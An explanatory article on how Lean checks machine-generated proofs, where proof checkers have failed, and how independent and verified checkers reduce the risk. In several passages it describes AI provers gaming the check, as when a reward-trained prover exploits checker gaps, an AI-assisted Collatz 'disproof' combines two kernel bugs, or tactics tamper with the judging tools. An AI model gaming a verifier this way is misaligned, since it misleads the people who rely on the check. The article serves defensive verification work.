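# Automated checking of machine-generated formal proofs and their stated theorems

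## What a machine-checked proof is and what can still be wrong with it

A proof assistant is software that checks whether proofs follow the rules of a fixed logic. People or other programs write the theorems and proofs in a formal language. Well-known proof assistants include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Mizar. Mathematicians have used them to settle doubts about proofs that people had already written. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, who had small doubts about a proof he had worked on, challenged Lean users to formalize it. Johan Commelin and a team did so with only minor corrections, as Lean's developers recalled in a June 2026 talk.

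AI systems now write formal proofs, some of which run to millions of lines. Nobody can read a proof that long in full, so the machine check is often the main evidence that the reasoning holds. The strength of that evidence depends on what the machine checked.

Most of this work is done in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created and released in 2013. It uses the same syntax for programs, statements and proofs. Lean users share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib, so someone stating a theorem about prime numbers does not have to define "prime" first. According to Lean's developers, Mathlib contained more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors by June 2026.

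### One theorem in Lean

Goldbach's conjecture is a good example because its statement is short. It says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 is 3 + 5, and 20 is 7 + 13. The conjecture dates from 1742, and computers have confirmed it for even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody had proved it by late November 2026. In an interview for *数学家借助AI证明黎曼猜想？* (韩, 2026), the mathematician Xu Wenqiang of Tsinghua University suggested only that the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis might bring a proof of Goldbach closer.

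A conjecture without a proof still has a formal statement. Here is the one in Google DeepMind's *Goldbach's conjecture*, with Lean's placeholder where the proof would go:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (hn_even : Even n) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (q : ℕ), Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ n = p + q := by
  sorry
```

| In the code | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| `theorem goldbach` | "Theorem, under the name goldbach:" |
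| `(n : ℕ)` | "let n be a natural number" (0, 1, 2 and so on) |
| `(hn : 2 < n)` | "suppose that 2 is less than n; call this assumption hn" |
| `(hn_even : Even n)` | "suppose that n is even; call this assumption hn_even" |
| `:` at the end of the line | "then" |
| `∃ (p : ℕ) (q : ℕ),` | "there exist natural numbers p and q such that" |
| `Prime p ∧ Prime q` | "p is prime and q is prime" |
| `∧ n = p + q` | "and n equals p plus q" |
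| `:= by` | "Proof:" |
| `sorry` | "(missing)" |

The names `goldbach`, `hn` and `hn_even` are labels and have no effect on the mathematics. The theorem's meaning does depend on `Even` and `Prime`, which are not part of Lean's logic but are defined in Mathlib, where `Even n` means that n equals r + r for some r. To know what the theorem claims, a reader has to know these definitions and the ones they build on.

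The same conjecture can be stated correctly in more than one way. On Lean's public forum in 2023, Yury Kudryashov wrote it with the two assumptions in the opposite order, with `p + q = n` in place of `n = p + q`, and with `Nat.Prime` in place of `Prime`. Mathlib defines `Prime` for many number systems and `Nat.Prime` for the natural numbers, and it includes a theorem that the two agree on the natural numbers. A proof of either version converts into a proof of the other in a few lines, but a program that compares the two texts would count them as different theorems.

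### From source text to verdict

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Just as the number 3 has type `ℕ`, a proof that 3 is prime has type `Nat.Prime 3`. Proving a theorem means constructing an object whose type is the theorem's statement, and checking the proof means confirming that the object has that type.

On this view a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be a function. Its inputs would be a number n, a proof that n exceeds 2 and a proof that n is even, and its output would be two numbers with proofs that both are prime and that they add up to n. Nobody has such a function, but a single case of the conjecture is easy to prove and goes through the same stages:

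```lean
theorem goldbach_eight :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (q : ℕ), Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ 8 = p + q := by
  refine ⟨3, 5, ?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · exact Nat.prime_three
  · exact Nat.prime_five
  · rfl
```

Lean passes this text to the elaborator, the large and extensible part of the system that translates what a user writes into the low-level terms of the logic. The elaborator starts with the statement, where it has to determine what `+` means. The sign can stand for addition of natural numbers, real numbers, matrices and much else, and the elaborator infers from the types of p and q that here it means addition of natural numbers. It also expands notation and fills in details the author left out.

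Next, Lean runs the proof. The word `by` introduces a list of tactics, which are small programs that construct a proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares working with them to using a debugger: Lean displays a goal, which is what remains to be proved, and each tactic changes it. The line that starts with `refine` supplies 3 and 5 as the two primes and leaves three goals, one for each question mark. Mathlib's proofs that 3 and 5 are prime (`Nat.prime_three` and `Nat.prime_five`) close two of them. The tactic `rfl` closes the last by checking that both sides of 8 = 3 + 5 come to the same number.

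The tactics leave behind a proof term, the complete low-level object that stands for the whole proof. Without the details that Lean fills in, it looks like this:

```lean
Exists.intro 3 (Exists.intro 5
  (And.intro Nat.prime_three (And.intro Nat.prime_five (Eq.refl 8))))
```

Lean then passes the term and the statement to the kernel, the small part of the system that checks whether a finished proof obeys the rules of the logic. The kernel confirms that each piece of the term has the type its position requires; it does not check the tactics. `Nat.prime_three` has type `Nat.Prime 3`, which fits because the term names 3 as the first prime. If the term named 4 instead, the types would not match and the kernel would reject it. `Eq.refl 8` proves that 8 equals 8, and the kernel accepts it as a proof of 8 = 3 + 5 after computing the sum.

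This division of labour makes it reasonable to accept a proof from an unreliable source. Lecture notes from MIT class everything outside the kernel as untrusted search, including tactics and code from language models. A tactic may contain bugs and a model may guess, but the kernel should reject any bad term that results, and it does not matter how a good term was found.

Every proof ultimately rests on axioms, statements that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes the classes of two related objects equal when objects are grouped into classes. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. Lean also lets users declare their own axioms, and nothing prevents a user from declaring Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom and then "proving" it in one line. In *Formalizing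 Goldbach Conjecture Basics* (Vega, 2026), a learner posted a small Lean project, and a more experienced user advised against using axioms for results that ought to be true but still lack a proof. Such results should instead carry the placeholder `sorry`, which makes the gap plain.

When Lean successfully checks a theorem, the editor shows a pair of blue check marks beside it. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the marks mean that Lean has elaborated the statement using the notation and conventions of the theorem's file and its imports, and that the kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms declared in those files. The marks therefore still appear if an imported file redefines `Prime`, adds an axiom or contains an unfinished lemma.

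### Two questions and four things to establish

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. Lean can establish whether someone has proved a formal statement, but not whether that statement is the one people had in mind. It also doesn't check whether a result is worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

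In *Lean on Goldbach's conjecture*, Vega (2023), who had been learning Lean for a few days, announced a proof of the conjecture on the forum. The first version of the code contained only a statement, not a proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained that anybody can write the proposition 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean, but writing it down doesn't prove it.

The next version did contain a theorem with a proof, named `Goldbach_Proof`. It assumed two propositions, p and q, and a proof of each, and concluded "p and q". The author had meant p to be an inequality related to the conjecture and q to be the claim that a certain number is prime. But the code included these only as default values, to be used if nobody supplied others, so the theorem applied to any two propositions and had nothing to do with Goldbach. The proof was valid. As Buzzard told Vega, it established that if P and Q are true, then so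 is "P and Q".

A valid, machine-checked proof can still be mistaken for a proof of a stronger statement. *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (新智元, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, and that the proof passed Lean's check. The theorem is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two positive integers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Primes qualify because they have one prime factor, but 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3) also qualify, so the theorem allows 20 to be written as 8 + 12. Alexander Mangerel had proved the result in 2024 for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The new proof covers every even number above 2 without that assumption. It does not prove Goldbach's conjecture, which implies this theorem but does not follow from it.

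So a verdict of "accepted" is only part of what a reader of a machine-checked proof needs. A full check has to establish four things:

1. The proof is complete. The `goldbach` code above has a gap where its proof should be, and Lean will nevertheless process the file, print a warning and let later theorems build on it.
2. The proof obeys the rules. Each step follows by the logic, and the argument assumes nothing beyond the accepted axioms.
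3. The proof establishes the theorem that somebody set. `Goldbach_Proof` was complete and obeyed the rules, and it failed here.
4. The formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose that whoever typed the statement of Goldbach's conjecture had left out `Prime q`. The theorem would then be trivial: take 2 for p and n − 2 for q. A proof of it could pass every other check.

Lean users had arrived at a similar list from practice. Dillies (2025), advising others on the forum about AI-generated proofs, recommended checking the statement and every definition it depends on, looking for placeholders and for odd notation or code that changes how Lean behaves, and confirming that the theorem exists in Lean's records. The last check is there because an earlier bug had let Lean drop a faulty theorem without any visible error.

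A program can determine whether a proof is complete, whether it is legitimate, and whether it proves a particular formal statement. Checking that the formal statement has the intended meaning is harder, because that meaning exists only as an idea or a sentence in ordinary language. A person can check a formal statement of Goldbach's conjecture in a minute, because it is one line long and uses two familiar definitions. Statements from current research can depend on long chains of definitions, some written specifically for that statement, and an error in any of them changes the claim.

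### Honest and malicious proofs

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it comes from. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if it aims for a valid proof. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, and even faulty tactics, but no code that clearly serves only to bypass the system, such as the setting `debug.skipKernelTC`, which skips the kernel's check. Malicious code deliberately tries to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. Lean's developers include unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in this category.

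It is sensible to check a machine-generated proof as if it might be malicious, even when nobody suspects the model of ill will. A colleague who reads a person's proof relies a good deal on the author's wish to be right. A system that generates thousands of attempts and keeps whichever one Lean accepts offers no such reassurance, because it will also keep an incorrect proof that slips through a gap in the check. Tactics are also programs that run whenever Lean builds a file, and they can do anything on the computer that other programs can, including tampering with the tools that judge the proof. For an honest proof, the check marks and a look at the axioms are usually enough. Where malice is possible, Lean's developers recommend comparing the submission with a separate, trusted copy of the statement.

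Developers of AI provers rely on these checks in training, where a model earns a reward each time the proof assistant accepts a proof. If the proof assistant wrongly accepts one, the reward reinforces whatever the model did to produce it. In the discussion of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant said that Lean appeared to be the dominant proof assistant for this work.

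Benchmarks score provers by the number of statements for which they find an accepted proof. The Goldbach statement above comes from *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of open problems stated in Lean without proofs, whose purposes include benchmarking. An error in one of its statements could give a prover credit for solving a famous problem when it had solved an easy one. Prize competitions and marketplaces for proofs add a financial incentive, and The Lean Language Reference lists both among its high-risk uses, along with unaligned AI.

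Mathematicians have always had to take some results on trust, because no one can verify everything that a new paper builds on. They used to rely on authors they knew and journals they respected, but neither helps much with a proof from a machine. As recently as 2023, in the exchange about Goldbach, Kudryashov remarked that no AI could yet generate nontrivial proofs, and that he did not expect one to in the next few years. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says this is too long for any human to read. Kontorovich, whom the Associated Press interviewed for *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), did not yet understand the argument.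 He said the computer is "way pickier than I am", and that a proof it accepts will very probably convince him too, once he has done the work of following it.

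## How the kernel checks a proof, and where kernels have failed

Lean's elaborator converts a theorem into a declaration and passes it to the kernel. The declaration has three parts: a name, a type (the theorem's statement) and a value (the proof term). It contains no tactics or convenient notation. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, describes what the kernel does next.

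### How the kernel reads a declaration

The kernel keeps an environment, a record of the declarations it has accepted so far. Before it turns to the proof, it tests the new declaration in four ways:

- The name must be new. If a later declaration could take over the name `Prime`, theorems about primes would change their meaning after the kernel had accepted them.
- The declaration must not list the same universe parameter twice. Universes are numbered levels into which Lean sorts its types, to block paradoxes like that of the set of all sets. A declaration can leave its level open as a parameter.
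- The statement must be a type. The number 5 is not one, so it cannot serve as a statement.
- The statement must have no free variables, meaning variables that nothing in it introduces. "n is even" makes no definite claim until something fixes what n is.

The kernel then computes the type of the proof term. Every name in the term refers to an earlier declaration whose type is already stored, so the kernel can look up these types and combine them. For example, if f turns a proof of A into a proof of B, and a is a proof of A, then f applied to a is a proof of B.

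Last, the kernel tests whether the inferred type is definitionally equal to the statement. Two expressions are definitionally equal if they become the same after the kernel unfolds definitions, carries out computations and applies a few extra rules. One of these rules, proof irrelevance, makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal. If the test succeeds, the kernel adds the theorem to the environment, and later proofs can use it. A proof cannot use the theorem it is proving, because the theorem's name is not in the environment until the check succeeds.

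### A small proof checked by hand

In Lean, `Nat.succ n` is the successor of n, the next natural number after it. This theorem says that adding 1 to a number gives its successor:

```lean
theorem add_one_is_succ : ∀ n : ℕ, n + 1 = Nat.succ n :=
  fun n => Eq.refl (Nat.succ n)
```

The symbol `∀` means "for every". The proof term is a function that takes a number n and returns `Eq.refl (Nat.succ n)`. `Eq.refl` is Lean's basic proof of equality. For any object a, `Eq.refl a` has type `a = a`.

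The name is new, the statement is a type, and `∀ n` introduces its only variable, so the declaration passes the opening tests. To infer the type of the proof term, the kernel steps inside the function and treats n as some fixed but unknown number. There it finds `Eq.refl` applied to `Nat.succ n`, which has type `Nat.succ n = Nat.succ n`. Stepping back out, it concludes that the whole term proves this:

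```lean
∀ n : ℕ, Nat.succ n = Nat.succ n
```

This expression still differs from the stated theorem. Both begin with `∀ n : ℕ` and have the same right-hand side, so the kernel only has to compare `Nat.succ n` with `n + 1`. Lean defines addition by two rules. Adding 0 to n gives n, and adding the successor of m to n gives the successor of n + m. Since 1 is the successor of 0, the second rule turns `n + 1` into `Nat.succ (n + 0)`, and the first turns that into `Nat.succ n`. The two expressions now match, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

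The kernel rejects `Eq.refl n` as a proof of the similar theorem `0 + n = n`. It infers the type `n = n` for the proof, so it has to compare `0 + n` with `n`. The two rules for addition apply only when the second number is 0 or a successor. Here the second number is the unknown `n`, so neither rule applies and the kernel cannot reduce `0 + n` any further. The theorem is true, but it needs a proof by induction. A rejection means only that the given term is not a proof of the given statement.

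### Inductive types

Induction is not one of the kernel's built-in rules. It comes from the declaration of the natural numbers, which is an example of an inductive type:

```lean
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ (n : Nat) : Nat
```

The declaration of an inductive type lists its constructors, the ways to make an object of that type. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel uses this list to generate a recursor, which is the type's induction principle. For natural numbers, the principle is that a property holds for all of them if it holds for zero and carries over from each n to its successor. The recursor also has computation rules, which the kernel uses to evaluate definitions such as addition.

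The kernel has to check these declarations closely, because a badly formed type can make the whole logic inconsistent. Suppose someone declares a type `Bad` whose only constructor takes a proof that `Bad` is empty and returns an object of type `Bad`. Any object of type `Bad` would then contain a proof that `Bad` is empty, so `Bad` must be empty. But the constructor can turn a proof that `Bad` is empty into an object of type `Bad`, which is a contradiction. The kernel prevents this by rejecting any type that appears in such a position in its own constructors.

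Types can also nest. A tree might consist of a node with a list of smaller trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree) : Tree
```

Here `Tree` appears inside `List`, a type declared earlier. The kernel builds an auxiliary type, a copy of `List` that holds only trees, and checks it together with `Tree`. This translation is more intricate than the rest of the kernel's work, and several of the bugs described below were in or near it.

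### Why everything else can go untrusted

The kernel computes the type of every proof term itself, so it does not matter which tactic or model produced the term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, who calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant meets the criterion by producing proof terms in a small kernel language, even if the procedures that search for them are complicated.

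The argument has a gap if the proof is checked only inside Lean. Tactics run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one can interfere with what the kernel receives or with what Lean reports afterwards. The guide therefore says that users who do not export a proof are also trusting the elaborator, the parser and everything else outside the kernel. An exporter writes the declarations to a file in the kernel's own language, and a separate program checks the file. The exporter doesn't need to be trustworthy either. If it garbled a theorem, the checker would print the garbled version, and a reader could see that it was the wrong theorem.

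These files are not meant for people to read. In the discussion of *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner 2026), the Lean user James Hanson reported that a one-line theorem about addition and the definitions it depends on took 572 lines to export.

Checking an exported proof still requires trusting that Lean's logic is consistent, that the checker implements it correctly, and that the checker's compiler, its library for large numbers, the operating system and the hardware all work. This is far less than the whole of Lean, but a mistake here does more harm than one elsewhere in Lean. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Its effects are rarely limited to one area of mathematics, because in Lean's logic any statement follows from `False`, the proposition that has no proof. Anyone who can use the bug to prove `False` can also prove Goldbach's conjecture, its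 negation, or any other statement.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove it. The code contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

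*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, reproduces much of the account that Lean's developers later published. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a short proof of `False` and reported it as bug #14576. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and it went out in a point release dated the same day.

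The bug was in how the kernel translated nested inductive types. When the kernel built its auxiliary copy of the outer type, it left out any parameter that the type's constructors did not mention. It then checked the copy, so it never checked the expression supplied for the missing parameter. A carefully built declaration could use a meaningless expression there to prove `False`.

Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks those arguments before they reach the kernel. The repository used metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the declaration straight to the kernel. The postmortem describes the fault as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. It therefore affected only programs with the same omission, whereas a contradiction in the theory would undermine every correct checker.

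Some of Lean's stricter safeguards did not help. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the fix, warned that the exploit worked even with Comparator, a tool that compares a submission with a trusted statement. An independent checker should then have caught the exploit. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did inspect the place the kernel had missed, but the Collatz proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda.

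It did so because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda had failed to verify the type name in a projection, an expression that extracts one field from a structured object. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. The old nanoda would accept the expression hidden in the spot that the kernel never inspected.

It is unclear how the proof came to rely on two flaws at once. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

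The postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. It adds that people who rely on this method need current versions of both programs. Lean's developers also promised more testing and more independent implementations. The Lean Kernel Arena, described below, now includes the case as *Test "nested-unused-param"*. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts the false proof, and the current version rejects it.

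### Other bugs found in 2026

On July 22, six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers released a fix for another soundness bug, #14484, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel lacked a test of the kind listed at the start of this section. It checked that the values of definitions and theorems had no free variables, but it did not check this for opaque declarations, whose contents the rest of Lean cannot unfold.

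Bug #14484 also let a malicious program prove `False`, though it mattered less in practice. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the malicious code had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. Anyone who checked the proof with Comparator was safe.

After these reports, the developers reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated August 10, lists five soundness bugs (including the two above), a possible sixth, and several changes that only make the kernel stricter. Comparator users were exposed to two of the five unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda. These were the Collatz bug and a failure to recognize certain universe levels that can turn out to be the level of propositions.

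Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more bugs, found with the company's internal models. Each affected a different part of the system. The fixes first appeared in a patch release on August 21.

Bug #14806 was in a cache. Testing definitional equality is slow, so the kernel cached the pairs it had already found equal. It stored them in groups, so if it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal too. That inference is mathematically sound, but the kernel's equality test is incomplete and can fail to confirm directly that A equals C. The result could therefore depend on which pairs the kernel had tested earlier. A crafted input used this inconsistency to make the kernel build a recursor whose type and computation rule did not match. The kernel now caches only the exact pairs it has tested.

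Bug #14807 involved proof irrelevance, Lean's rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal. Because of this rule, Lean must forbid extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, two equal proofs could contain different numbers, and those numbers would have to be equal. The kernel enforces this restriction by testing whether an expression is a proposition. If the test was inconclusive, the kernel treated the expression as not a proposition and skipped the restriction instead of rejecting the expression.

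The last one, #14838, was a bug in memory management, not logic. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object to determine when to free its memory, and it stored the count in a 32-bit number. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the count overflow, corrupt memory and use the corruption to prove `False`. The same patch release also required a newer version of GMP, Lean's library for arithmetic on large numbers, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Bugs in older versions of GMP could make Lean produce incorrect results in rare cases.

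Rocq, another proof assistant, has had the same problem as Lean. In 2026, a search with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly found seven bugs in its kernel.

These finds cast little doubt on proofs that people write in good faith. All three of Selsam's bugs need a deliberately constructed input, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for a project that only processes its own code. The finds do weaken a common reason for trusting the kernel, that it is small enough to get right. To check all of Mathlib in reasonable time, a kernel needs caches, fast arithmetic and memory management, and two of the three bugs were in those parts.

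One of the resulting changes makes the kernel check the recursors it generates, which it used to install without further checks. It now confirms that each recursor has a valid type and that its computation rules preserve that type.

### Independent checkers and the Lean Kernel Arena

An independent checker is a separately written program that re-checks the same exported proof terms. Its users no longer depend on Lean's own code, but they still depend on Lean's logic and on whoever wrote the checker. Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for these programs, in January 2026, when there were few to test. By late February it had five, and he described three of them as serious and complete: the official kernel, nanoda, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean.

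By late November the Lean Kernel Arena had 36 proof checkers, written in languages including COBOL, Fortran and TeX. It runs each one on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The valid tests range from definitions of a few lines to all of Mathlib, a 5.9 GB file. Another 30 tests are corner cases with no right answer and do not count towards the ranking.

An entry can also decline a test. The checker does this by returning a different exit code from the one for an invalid proof, according to the page for a dummy entry, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-decline"*. A checker that doesn't support part of Lean's logic can therefore avoid giving wrong answers about it. The Arena also counts a crash or a timeout as declining, and excludes declined tests from the correctness score.

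The ranking puts soundness first. It sorts entries by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept, and then by how many valid proofs they wrongly reject. Ties go to the entry that checks Mathlib faster, with those that cannot check it at all placed lower, and the number of declined tests comes last. These seven entries, in order of rank, give an idea of the spread:

| Entry | Language | Invalid tests: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid tests: accepted / rejected / declined | Time for Mathlib |
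|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 63 seconds |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 9.6 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16.0 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 17.0 minutes |
| official kernel | C++ | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 minutes |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 84 / 2 / 11 | 116 / 1 / 33 | not completed |

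The Arena calculates these processor times from the number of instructions each program executes, so that results from different machines are comparable. Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted no invalid proofs, and 11 of those 27 gave the right answer on all 247 scored tests. The other nine entries each accepted between one and six invalid proofs. One of the nine, metalean-fast, still accepted the test made from the Collatz bug.

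A perfect score in the Lean Kernel Arena does not show that a kernel is sound. In February, Breitner wrote that the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean had each passed every test in the Arena, although not all at the same time. By the end of August, all three were known to have had soundness bugs. The suite can only test for faults that somebody has thought of, and it grows when somebody finds a new one. According to the Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the Arena also cannot distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so a crash on an invalid proof would count as a correct answer.

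The 36 entries are also not all independent of one another. Several are versions of the same program, such as kefir and kefir-wasm, and developers of checkers borrow code from one another. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental checker that began as a copy of nanoda and was no longer among the entries in late November. The developer of kiota, which is among them, specifies in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* that it did not begin that way. AI agents have made new checkers much easier to write. An agent running on Claude Code wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, which accepted two of the invalid tests, although the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls it sound by construction on whatever it accepts.

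### Do independent checkers fail independently?

One reason to use a second checker is that a bad proof is less likely to get past two checkers than one. If each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one bad proof in a million.

This reasoning applies to accidental errors, because an honest mistake or a buggy tactic has no particular tendency to produce a term that exploits flaws in two different checkers. A prover that searches for whatever the checkers will accept does not produce bad proofs at random. *Type Checking in Lean 4* compares a set of checkers to overlapping circles in a Venn diagram, where the user trusts that the region inside all of them contains no soundness problems. The Collatz proof was in that region, even though the two checkers had no bug in common. One term can contain several exploits, so an attacker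 only needs a flaw in each checker and a way to exploit them all in the same term.

The second checker was still worth having. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug before Kumar published the repository, so the current version would have rejected the "disproof". Finding two compatible bugs is harder than finding one, and the attack stops working as soon as either is fixed.

Separately written programs can also make the same mistake. Nanoda accepted the false proof built on #14807, the bug about extracting data from proofs, because its own code had the same weakness. Nanoda and lean4lean fared differently against four of the official kernel's bugs:

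| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| #14576, nested types (Collatz) | did not share it, but an old version accepted the proof through another bug | shared it |
| #14806, cached equalities | rejected both known exploits | not reported |
| #14807, data extracted from proofs | accepted the false proof | believed unaffected |
| #14838, overflowing reference count | unaffected | not reported, but runs on the same runtime |

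Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Nanoda's overlap with the official kernel is harder to explain, but the lack of a clear specification probably contributes. Breitner pointed out that people who write checkers have little to go on apart from the official kernel's behaviour. At the Arena's launch, for example, nanoda accepted theorems whose statements were not propositions. This could not lead to a proof of `False`, but Bailey added the test anyway so that nanoda would match the official kernel. Matching it in doubtful cases will sometimes mean copying its errors.

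So how differently the checkers work matters more than how many there are. Neither nanoda nor lean4lean would have caught every bug in the table, but at least one of them stopped, or probably would have stopped, each fault in the kernel's own logic, if nanoda was up to date. Breitner has since written another checker, lean-inductive-models, which also caught both exploits of the cache bug.

### Proving a checker correct

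Instead of comparing programs, one can try to prove that a checker never accepts a bad proof. This requires a precise definition of the rules of Lean's logic, a theorem that the checker accepts only what those rules allow, and an argument that the rules are consistent. The theorem would rule out implementation bugs like the Collatz one.

Lean4Lean is the best-documented attempt to verify a kernel for Lean. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, introduced it as the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official one. It could verify all of Mathlib, taking 20% to 50% longer than the official checker. Because it is written in Lean, Carneiro could state and prove theorems about its code in Lean. The paper defines Lean's type theory, proves some theorems about it and proves parts of the kernel correct. The work also uncovered a soundness bug.

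The proof was far from covering the whole program. Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, lists files that prove the correctness of basic operations on expressions and universe levels. It describes the file on unique typing, the property that a term has essentially only one type, as containing conjectures. Lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, so no valid proof of correctness can have covered that version of its code for nested inductive types.

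Two of the newer Arena entries, con-leche and con-ron, are also part of the effort to build checkers with correctness proofs. Both check all of Mathlib and gave no wrong answers. They decline the same nine tests, including a large file called cedar and some small tests of local definitions. It makes sense for such a checker to refuse input its authors can't vouch for. The scores don't measure how much of either program has been proved correct.

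Work on other logics has gone further. Candle is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, whose logic is simpler than Lean's. Its developers wrote it in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle produces is true under the standard interpretation of that logic. The proof covers the machine code as well as the source code. Candle cannot check Lean proofs, but it shows that a complete proof of this kind is possible for a working proof assistant. For Rocq, the MetaCoq project has verified a type checker for a large part of the logic. This work also revealed that the official checker rejected some valid input, a bug that has since been fixed.

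Even a complete proof that a kernel is correct leaves some things to trust. The definition of the rules has to match the logic people think they are using. The rules also have to be consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Carneiro argued on paper in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory with certain additional axioms is, but the lean4lean project has not finished a machine-checked version of that argument. The proof assistant that checks the correctness proof must also be trusted, and for lean4lean that is Lean.

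A checker depends on its compiler, its runtime and the machine it runs on, as well as its source code. A correctness proof for lean4lean's source would not have ruled out the reference-count bug, because the bug was not in the source. Candle's proof extends below the source code, but it still relies on HOL4, on a mathematical model of the processor and on the hardware behaving as modeled.

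## Finding placeholders, extra axioms and missing proofs

Lean accepts Google DeepMind's unproved `goldbach` with only a warning. The elaborator replaces the `sorry` in its proof with `sorryAx`, an axiom that supplies an object of any type and therefore a proof of any statement. The kernel accepts the result because an axiom counts as a proof of whatever it states, and Lean adds `goldbach` to the environment like any other theorem.

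Later theorems can now use `goldbach`:

```lean
theorem goldbach_hundred :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (q : ℕ), Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ 100 = p + q :=
  goldbach 100 (by norm_num) ⟨50, rfl⟩
```

The proof applies `goldbach` to the number 100 and supplies the two facts it needs, that 2 is less than 100 and that 100 is 50 + 50. It contains no `sorry` of its own, so Lean prints no warning for it and the blue check marks appear beside it. The theorem is true, since 100 is 3 + 97, but this code doesn't prove it, because it gets its two primes from `goldbach`, which nobody has proved. In a large project, the only warning may be in a file that the reader never opens.

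### Listing the axioms

The command `#print axioms goldbach_hundred` makes Lean list every axiom that the theorem uses, either directly or through other theorems. Here the list includes `sorryAx`, which exposes the gap. The Lean Language Reference explains how to read the entries:

| Entry in the list | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | The three standard axioms. A proof may use all, some or none of them. |
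| `sorryAx` | The theorem, or something it depends on, is unfinished. |
| a name containing `_native` | Part of the proof is a calculation by compiled code. |
| any other name | Somebody declared an extra axiom, and the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom. |

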